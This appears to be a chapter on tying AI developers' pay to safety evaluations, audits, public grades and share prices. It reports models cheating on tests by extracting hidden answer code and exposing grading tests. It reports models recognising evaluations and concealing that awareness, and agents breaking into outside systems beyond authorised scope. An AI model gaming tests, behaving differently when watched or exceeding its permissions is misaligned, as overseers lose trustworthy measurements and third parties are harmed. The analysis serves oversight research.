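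Developers tend to test for hazards that people have already described. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They found that 170 covered only known risks with known triggers, such as a fixed list of harmful requests. Only two tested for unforeseen dangers. A bonus plan based on existing benchmarks would therefore pay staff almost entirely for preventing familiar failures.

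Testers call the third step elicitation. A half-hearted search for a dangerous ability makes the model look incapable, and a half-hearted attack on a safeguard makes the safeguard look strong, so both make the company look safer. Outside testers can try harder, but only as far as their access allows. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the company supplied the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. With only the final model, METR might have recorded a lower capability score because the model had refused some of the tasks.

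Safety benchmark scores usually don't reflect how bad a failure is. An agent that reads one file without permission and an agent that shuts down a hospital's network could each count as one failure. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, about 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and only 36 distinguish between levels of harm. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey of 40 benchmarks, also found few that weight failures by severity.

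Pass rates also leave out how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused requests about self-harm and hateful or toxic requests at similar rates, 97.8% and 95.1%. Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that the model answers by how common such requests are in real conversations. On that basis, its answers to hateful or toxic requests would be about six times as common as its answers to requests about self-harm.

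### Three scores for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a model's score can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the model spends running. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the software tasks that would take a person two hours.

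GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, its early submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. METR had to decide how to treat those runs.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
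|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The results differ so much because they depend on how testers count cheating. Suppose a model attempts 20 long tasks, solves six honestly, cheats on eight and fails the other six. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the testers discard the runs where it cheated.

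METR does not consider any of the three estimates robust. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so discarding a few runs can remove much of the evidence about long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

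Suppose an executive loses her bonus if the company releases a model with a time horizon above 40 hours without extra safeguards. She keeps the bonus if the horizon is 11.3 hours and loses it if the horizon is 71. Her contract could avoid a dispute by adopting METR's standard rule in advance, but she would then benefit from the model's cheating. Under that rule, a model that takes a shortcut on a 20-hour task gets no credit, even if it could have solved the task without cheating, so more cheating can mean a shorter horizon. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks affect how often models cheat, so staff might be able to change the score by rewriting a sentence of the instructions.

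Based on other test results and the long-term trend, METR still believed that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A board could reasonably rely on that judgement, but an arbitrator would find it hard to enforce a bonus that depended on it.

### Tests that reject correct answers

METR could see that its result was unreliable and reported this straight away. But flaws in the tasks can go unnoticed for years, as they did in SWE-bench, a popular test of whether models can fix bugs in real software. The model reads a description of a bug and changes the code. Automated checks that the model can't see then test the fix.

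SWE-bench appeared in 2023. OpenAI found that some of the benchmark's checks rejected correct fixes, so it had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and developers widely adopted the new version.

Eighteen months later, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) advised them to stop using the benchmark. The company had at least six engineers check each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed to solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem required a function to have a particular name that the description never mentioned.

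That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the test. If no legitimate solution could pass them, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best models had reached 80.9%, after gaining only six percentage points in six months. A board might have concluded that progress in AI coding was slowing, when the models were running out of problems they could fairly solve.

Other faults raised scores. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which means it had been trained on those tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

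OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew that advice too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents found 200 of the test's 731 tasks broken, and human engineers found 249. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks. At most 531 of the 731 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some checks accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models were copying solutions from the projects' past records.

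Both versions test capability, so their flaws don't show that safety tests are equally bad. But their results can affect safety decisions. OpenAI uses capability tests when it applies its Preparedness Framework, and the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says the organisation adopted the test partly to inform discussions of AI safety. A test that rejects correct answers makes a model look weaker than it is, which could keep its measured capability below a danger threshold.

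OpenAI found these faults itself and published them. Managers whose bonuses depended on the scores would have had less reason to commission the audits, especially if the errors were in their favour.

### Safety tests that measure capability

A test can have correct answers and still measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether models score better on safety tests simply because they are more capable. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

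The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale and combined them into a single capability score for each model. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

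| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
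| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two US college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety tests are closely correlated with capability.

If a safety team earned a bonus for a higher TruthfulQA score, it would probably get the bonus whenever the company trained a larger model, whatever the team had done. A team paid to reduce sycophancy could do excellent work and still lose its bonus because the larger model was more sycophantic to begin with.

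The improvement in TruthfulQA may be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is more truthful, but the company would have got it anyway. A board could instead pay for the difference between a model's score and the average score of equally capable models. Holmstrom's informativeness principle supports this, because knowing the model's capability helps the board work out how much of the score came from the safety team.

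The models in that study are now old, so the correlations may have changed. More recent work has found further problems with the scores. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four tests of agent safety on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether the agent in a stored record behaved unsafely. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct.

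About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would catch all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings would be correct, so its F1 would be:

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

On R-Judge, a model that flags every record as unsafe gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. An engineer paid a bonus for a high F1 score could therefore beat those five by making her model flag everything. The choice of score also affects how much R-Judge measures capability. F1 correlates at 0.76 with a standard test of knowledge, but the share of safe records that a model correctly clears correlates at only 0.16.

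Different safety tests can also put the same model at opposite ends of a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, came first out of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognizing harmless records as safe in R-Judge and second to last at resisting instructions that attackers had hidden in its data. A model that tries a harmful task and fails gets the same AgentHarm score as one that refuses, so a weak model can look safe. If a company chose its test after seeing the results, it could present Llama-3.1-8B as the safest of the 18 models or as one of the least safe.

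Each test was designed to measure a different behaviour, so Wang and colleagues don't regard the disagreement between the tests as proof that any of them is bad. But the terms of a bonus should specify which behaviour is being rewarded, because "scores well on agent safety" could refer to any of them.

### When the model recognises the test

A score also says less about everyday behaviour if the model acts differently when it recognises a test. Take a model that breaks its rules in 10% of real tasks but never breaks them when it realises it is in a test. The testers will then find:

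measured rate = rate in real use × (1 − share of tests the model recognises)

If a model misbehaves in 10% of real interactions but never in tests it recognises, and it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate will be 5%. If a later version recognises three quarters, the measured rate will fall to 2.5%, and staff may earn a bonus for halving it although customers see no improvement. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model may behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

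Recent models can often tell when they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a rise in stated awareness from about 2% to 20.6%. The higher figure comes from an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that a model shown one transcript of each kind would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

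These figures measure what models can detect when asked, and models may not do this unprompted. The transcripts of real use came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic. Using the same questions for every model also understated some models' ability by up to 0.08.

Developers can also count how often a model mentions that it may be in a test. According to Forkast, Apollo Research found such remarks in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The lower rate could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests, or that it recognised as many but mentioned them less often.

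The second explanation is plausible because a model's answers may not reliably show what it has detected. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal signals in six models that separated test prompts from ordinary conversation. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted whether an answer would show any. A bonus for reducing stated awareness could therefore pay out for models that still detect tests but don't say so.

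Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which adding or removing a model's thoughts about being tested changed how often it took covert actions, but also work by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model can have one without much of the other.

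Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that frontier models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

This can happen without staff intending it. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they would be graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. But someone whose bonus depends on the score has little reason to fix the problem, since more realistic tests cost money and would probably lower the score.

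She could also train the model not to reveal bad intentions in its written reasoning. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this, and it took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because any worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to hide it. A bonus for fewer detected violations would pay out even if the models were only hiding them.

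### When the company changes the threshold

A developer can also turn a failure into a pass by changing the threshold or the required response when a model reaches it. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the new version dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for that condition is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it.

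Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven reviewers for the Future of Life Institute accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or removing commitments to pause. The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several of the reviewers are prominent advocates of caution. Someone who thinks that pausing alone achieves nothing could see the same changes as sensible.

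Even a wise change to the rule matters when a bonus depends on it. Suppose Anthropic had promised its executives $1 million each for following the company's safety policy throughout 2026. Continuing to train a dangerous model without adequate safeguards could have cost them the bonus in January, but not in March if a competitor was close behind.

A contract could avoid this by using the version of the policy in force when the year began, but it would then keep that version's mistakes. A three-year plan from late 2024 with a threshold based on SWE-bench Verified would still depend on that test in 2027, long after OpenAI had shown it to be faulty. The plan would need a way to replace a faulty test without letting the people it pays choose the replacement.

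### Why evaluations are still useful

Evaluations can produce in days evidence that would take decades to collect from incident records. A developer would need only about 900 staged attempts to tell whether an agent leaves its sandbox 2% of the time rather than 1%, with the same chances of error as in the 91-year test of incident rates. The developer could run the test again after each repair, and an outsider with access to the model could check the result. But the attempts would have to cover different situations, because repeating one situation 900 times would reveal little about any other.

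Evaluations can also be specific enough to show who should fix a problem. If an agent obeys instructions hidden in a web page, the company knows which safeguard failed and which team maintains it. Narrow tests of the same behaviour can also agree with each other. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate test of resistance to harmful requests, after accounting for the models' general knowledge. They compared only 19 models, so the true correlation could be much lower, but the result suggests that the two tests measure something in common.

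Test results can also lead a company to give up revenue. In September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The decision came after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and other outside systems over the summer, so the company had strong reasons to take a bad result seriously. But an executive with a large bonus for an October launch would have had a reason to narrow the definition of "authorised scope" or ask for one more run.

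## Audits and outside evaluators as a basis for pay

A board that worries about executives slanting their own test results in their favor can bring in an outside evaluator to check them. Whether the board should also tie pay to the findings depends on what the evaluator can check, and on who chose the evaluator and can replace them.

### What an audit can establish

An auditor may try to establish that a developer followed a procedure, that a result it reported is accurate, or that a system is safe. Each of these is much harder to establish than the one before. The test of 500 requests for help with a cyberattack, which a model passed by complying with fewer than five, shows why.

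With dated records and a few interviews, an auditor can fairly easily check that the developer ran the test before release and that the right person approved the result, without using the model. Two competent auditors would usually reach the same answer. But both would pass a developer whose engineers had trained the model on the wording of the test, unless the written procedure forbade it.

She needs the transcripts, the scoring rule and the exact version of the model to rerun the test and confirm that the model complied with only two requests. The transcripts might show that an engineer had counted doubtful answers as refusals. She would also need training records to find out whether the model had learned the test, or she could write 500 new requests and compare the results. This work takes technical skill and computing time, and the developer has to trust her with material that a competitor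 or a thief would want.

No set of records can establish that a model is safe. Suppose an outside evaluator makes 3,000 varied attempts to get round a model's safeguards and they all fail. She can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts of that kind would succeed. If real attackers made a million attempts, that would still allow for up to 1,000 successes, and her result covers only the kinds of attack she thought of. It may also be too favourable if the model detected the test. To judge the model's safety, she would also have to examine the company's monitoring, its protection against theft and how its executives decide to launch. Another expert with the same access could still disagree with her conclusion.

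A board could base a bonus on whether the developer followed its procedure, which an arbitrator could easily verify, but the procedure may have little to do with safety. A finding that the model is safe would be closer to what the board wants to pay for, but much harder to defend in a dispute. The accuracy of a reported result lies between the two. A board could make it a condition of another bonus by paying for a good test score only if an outsider can reproduce it.

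### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to overlook problems. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested the effect of removing that reason.

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to send its environmental regulator a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify firms for inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

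The experiment ran for two years from 2009 and covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges measured a random fifth of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
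- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To check the accuracy of audits under the old system, the colleges also took new measurements at some of the plants that had kept it. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Some 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who invents a reading has good reason to choose one in this range, because the plant passes and the reading isn't suspiciously low.

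Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. If auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, about a third of passes were wrong under the old system and about 8% were wrong under the new one. A bonus for passing would have gone to the wrong people at the same rates.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors.

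Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system about six months after the last audits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the improvement, so the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The estimate also depends partly on a few very high readings at plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They had reason to prefer the original estimate, because the plants with those very high readings had a record of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

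Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three parts together, so they can't say how much each contributed. They added pay for accuracy a year later, and reported pollution under the new system then rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which gives a better indication of that part's effect. This is still weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly chosen plants, since something else could have changed at the same time.

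#### Could AI auditing copy it?

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into it in proportion to their revenue, and the fund could pay the auditors. Assigning auditors at random would be harder because there are only a handful of developers and few qualified evaluators. A company may also object to an auditor it did not choose seeing its most valuable secrets.

Repeat measurements are even harder to apply to AI models, because two teams that attack the same model may find different weaknesses without either being careless, whereas two teams that sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. Repeat checks would work best where the auditor follows a fixed procedure, such as rerunning a named test on a named version of a model.

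Gujarat's regulator also acted on bad findings. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants that later submitted audits had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. An honest audit of an AI developer would have less effect if nobody could act on its findings. Tying executives' pay to the audit is one way to give the findings consequences. But it would also give those executives a personal reason to look for a lenient auditor, so it is safer when someone else chooses the auditor.

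### Bounties, and payments an assessor can lose

The Gujarat auditors earned more for accuracy, not for catching polluters. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to show why that distinction matters for AI.

In the model, AI companies must submit to private assessors licensed by the government. An assessor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, investing costs 1 unit of money and gives the assessor a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company. If it doesn't invest, it catches none. Companies see whether the assessor has invested, then decide whether to cut corners. The interesting cases are those in which companies behave safely if the assessor has invested and unsafely if it hasn't.

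Suppose the government offers a bounty of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company. An assessor that invests will deter companies from being unsafe, so it will catch nobody and lose 1, while an assessor that doesn't invest breaks even. Assessors therefore stop investing, and the companies become unsafe again. When companies respond this way, even a bounty of 12 would fail, because a good assessor would still have nobody to catch.

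A vigilant incentive, as Bova and colleagues call it, works the other way round. The government pays every assessor 1.2 and takes the money back if it finds that the assessor missed an unsafe company. An assessor that invests now keeps 0.2 after its costs. One that doesn't invest loses the payment when the companies misbehave and ends up with nothing.

| Scheme | Profit if the assessor invests | Profit if it doesn't |
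|---|---|---|
| Bounty of 1.2 | −1 | 0 |
| Vigilant payment of 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

More generally, the vigilant payment has to satisfy:

payment > extra cost of a good assessor ÷ (1 − q²)

Here q is the chance that a poor assessor catches an unsafe company. If q is zero, the payment only has to exceed the extra cost. If q is 0.5, it has to be a third higher than the extra cost, because a poor assessor will sometimes catch an unsafe company by luck and keep the money.

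The formula assumes that the government always learns about the violations an assessor missed, but it might learn about only some of them. A poor assessor that catches nobody would then often keep its payment. With a payment of 1.2, investing is worthwhile for the assessor only if the government discovers more than 83% of the missed violations. Raising the payment to 4 lowers that threshold to 25%. Even 25% may be hard to reach for AI, since the Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks. The government would need its own investigators and a way to recover the payment long after the audit.

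Bova and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the scheme. If companies come to behave safely whatever the assessor does, a lazy assessor also keeps its payment, so standards can slip until companies start cutting corners again. If companies are unsafe whatever the assessor does, a payment of 1.2 isn't enough to make investing worthwhile for the assessor. A much larger payment would fix that, but it would also encourage heavy oversight of systems that pose little risk. The model is also theoretical and uses no data from real AI assessors. Boards can still use its main lesson, that an outside evaluator who earns money only for finding problems will lose interest in a company that starts to behave well.

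### Who chooses, pays and dismisses AI auditors

Illinois and California passed laws on AI auditing in 2026, and several developers made voluntary promises. In most of these arrangements, the developer has much the same power over its auditor as the plants in Gujarat had over theirs before the experiment.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who can end the work |
|---|---|---|---|
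| Illinois audit law | The developer | The developer, but not according to the findings | The developer, by hiring someone else the next year |
| California SB 813 | A developer that wants an assessment | The developer, at market rates | The developer, and the state can withdraw its approval of the assessor |
| California AB 1405 | The buyer, from a state register | The buyer | The buyer, and the state can remove the auditor from the register |
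| White House accord | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule | No enforceable rule |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | The company, unless it agrees otherwise | The company, unless it agrees otherwise |

#### The state laws

Illinois was the first US state to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer may not make the auditor's fee depend on the results, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other.

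An auditor paid a fixed fee still has a financial interest in keeping the client. Suppose she charges $2 million a year and hopes to be rehired for four more years. If a critical report would raise the chance of losing that work by 30 percentage points, her expected loss from writing it is $2.4 million, more than her fee for the audit. The act's audit provisions set no minimum term and don't stop a developer from changing auditors after a critical report.

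The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, including the requirement to follow its own published safety framework, and must assess its internal controls. The auditor doesn't have to judge whether the developer's models are safe. Because the developer writes the framework, it decides how easy the audit will be to pass. An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise to test every new model for hacking skills once a month, but could hardly find that it broke a promise to test "regularly", so executives with a bonus for a clean audit would have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording. Switching to that wording would be visible, though, because the act requires the developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

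The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer can make her read them on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The act contains no explicit right to run the models. These terms are better suited to checking that staff followed a procedure than to reproducing a test result. Levi and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, those sums are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue.

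SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September, requires a state agency to develop, by the start of 2028, a way of approving "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), allows the companies being assessed to pay these organisations, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency's procedures for withdrawing approval must cover conflicts of interest and conduct that casts doubt on an organisation's integrity. An assessor that favoured one developer could lose all its other work that depended on state approval, which is a stronger deterrent than anything in the Illinois audit provisions.

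But no developer has to use one, and the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. A company sued over harm from its AI can cite an audit as relevant evidence, although the audit doesn't settle the case. That gives developers a reason to want an audit, especially a favourable one.

The other law, AB 1405, will require auditors to register with the state from 2029. Anyone will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove auditors from the register. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final version doesn't include that ban, so an auditor who hopes to work for the developer later may still have a reason to audit it leniently.

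Congress could override these laws. The Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers, and both California's governor and major AI companies want national standards. Federal legislation was still stalled on 10 September (MLex, 2026). The Illinois act lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits. A federal law that expressly displaced state rules could end the audit requirement. A company that ties a three-year bonus to its Illinois audit should decide in advance what happens to the bonus if the audit is no longer required.

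#### The voluntary promises

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that dismissed an auditor over unwelcome findings would risk its reputation and a reaction from the president, but not a lawsuit for breaking the accord.

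In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. He committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

An evaluator working on site could see things that an annual auditor would miss. For example, one might have questioned OpenAI's decision in late June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, to let a cyber test continue after an alert.

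An evaluator who has access to a developer is not necessarily independent of it. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that such auditing would be "company-controlled" until the companies settle and publish their commitments. A developer can end an evaluation by revoking the evaluator's access, and an evaluator who expects this may raise only some of her concerns.

Working closely with a company could also affect an embedded evaluator's judgement, even if nobody threatens her. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, but those auditors visited each plant for only about three days a year. An embedded evaluator would spend months at the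 company. If staff bonuses depended on her findings, she would know whose pay she was cutting, and the staff would have a reason to hide things from her.

### Public grades

Some organisations assess developers without asking permission or taking a fee. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators, including bug bounties and whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages their grades. In the summer 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

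The developers neither choose nor pay these reviewers, which removes the conflict of interest that auditors in Gujarat had. But the reviewers have far less access than an auditor. They work from public documents, research papers, benchmark results and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. The titles of the 37 indicators don't mention pay, and neither do the survey's section headings, which cover whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models, and safety practices and teams.

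A company could easily write such a grade into a bonus plan, because anyone can look it up. Suppose OpenAI had promised its executives $1 million each for keeping the C+ it received in the previous edition. It scored 2.28 this time, just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+. If every reviewer graded all six areas and each grade counted equally, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step each would have earned the bonus. The institute also added two indicators in this edition, on military use and on the handling of serious incidents, so a company's grade could change even if its conduct didn't.

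An executive in that position would look for easy ways to gain a few hundredths of a point. The indicators include whether the company takes part in the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a statement on superintelligence in October 2025. Answering the survey takes almost no effort compared with securing a data centre. The five companies that answered it also took the top five places. Answering may have helped their grades, or companies that take safety more seriously may be more willing to answer.

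The part of the index that grades safety frameworks has a similar weakness. Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth, and the institute lists a more detailed framework first among the company's improvements. A detailed framework is useful because outsiders can hold the company to it. But if bonuses depended on the framework grade, a good policy team could earn one by writing a better framework, even if no engineer followed it or changed a safeguard.

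The reviewers try to judge companies' conduct as well as their written policies. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also found that public reassurances from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' conduct. Judging conduct makes the index harder to game than a checklist, although the reviewers can only consider what has become public.

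The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. It placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing the company's broad set of evaluations and its work with outside testers. Five weeks later, during one of those evaluations, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

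## Market prices as a basis for pay, compared with evaluations and audits

A board might prefer to base executives' pay on a market price, such as the company's share price or the premium an insurer charges it, because a trader who overrates a company can lose a great deal of money. The reviewers who placed OpenAI first for risk assessment, by contrast, lost no money when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

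### Why contracts use prices

A share price is easy to write into a contract because an arbitrator can look up the closing price on the agreed date. The company doesn't have to hire an assessor or let anyone test its models, and pay doesn't depend on an auditor who could lose a client by reporting bad news.

Traders have a financial reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $80, and an analyst suspects that its safeguards are so weak that the shares are worth only $76. Confirming this would take $1 million of research. If she can borrow and sell a million shares at about $80 and buy them back later at $76, she makes $4 million before paying for the research, and her selling pushes the price towards the right level. If her orders move the price so quickly that she can sell only 200,000 shares, she makes $800,000 and the research isn't worth doing.

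*Market Liquidity and Performance Monitoring* (Holmstrom and Tirole, 1993) models how shareholders can use the share price to set a manager's pay. In the model, an outside investor studies the firm because she can profit by trading on what she learns, and her trades make the price more informative. She does more research when other people trade heavily for unrelated reasons, because their orders hide hers. The price is less informative when one large owner holds most of the shares.

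Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, although Alphabet and Microsoft, which also develop AI models, listed long ago. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, worth $81 billion in total. That was only about 5% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), but it is enough stock for an analyst with good information to make large trades. Her information will affect the price only if it changes what the shares are worth to their owners.

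### Harm that shareholders don't pay for

Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 1% chance this year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the shareholders' expected loss is at most $10 billion (1% of $1 trillion). The other $90 billion or more falls on other people, and the share price would not reflect it however much research traders did.

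A company's share price can even fall when the company reduces risk. Suppose it could halve the risk by delaying a launch, at a cost of $8 billion in profit. The delay would reduce total expected harm by $50 billion, but the owners' expected loss by only $5 billion. If traders knew all this, the company's value would fall by $3 billion when it announced the delay. An executive who owned 0.1% of the shares would lose $3 million for a decision that reduced the expected losses of everyone other than the owners by $45 billion.

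Some investors own shares in almost every large company, so they would also lose money if an AI disaster damaged the rest of the economy. They might vote for the delay. But the developer's share price depends on what the developer's own shares will earn, so the executive would still lose money from the delay.

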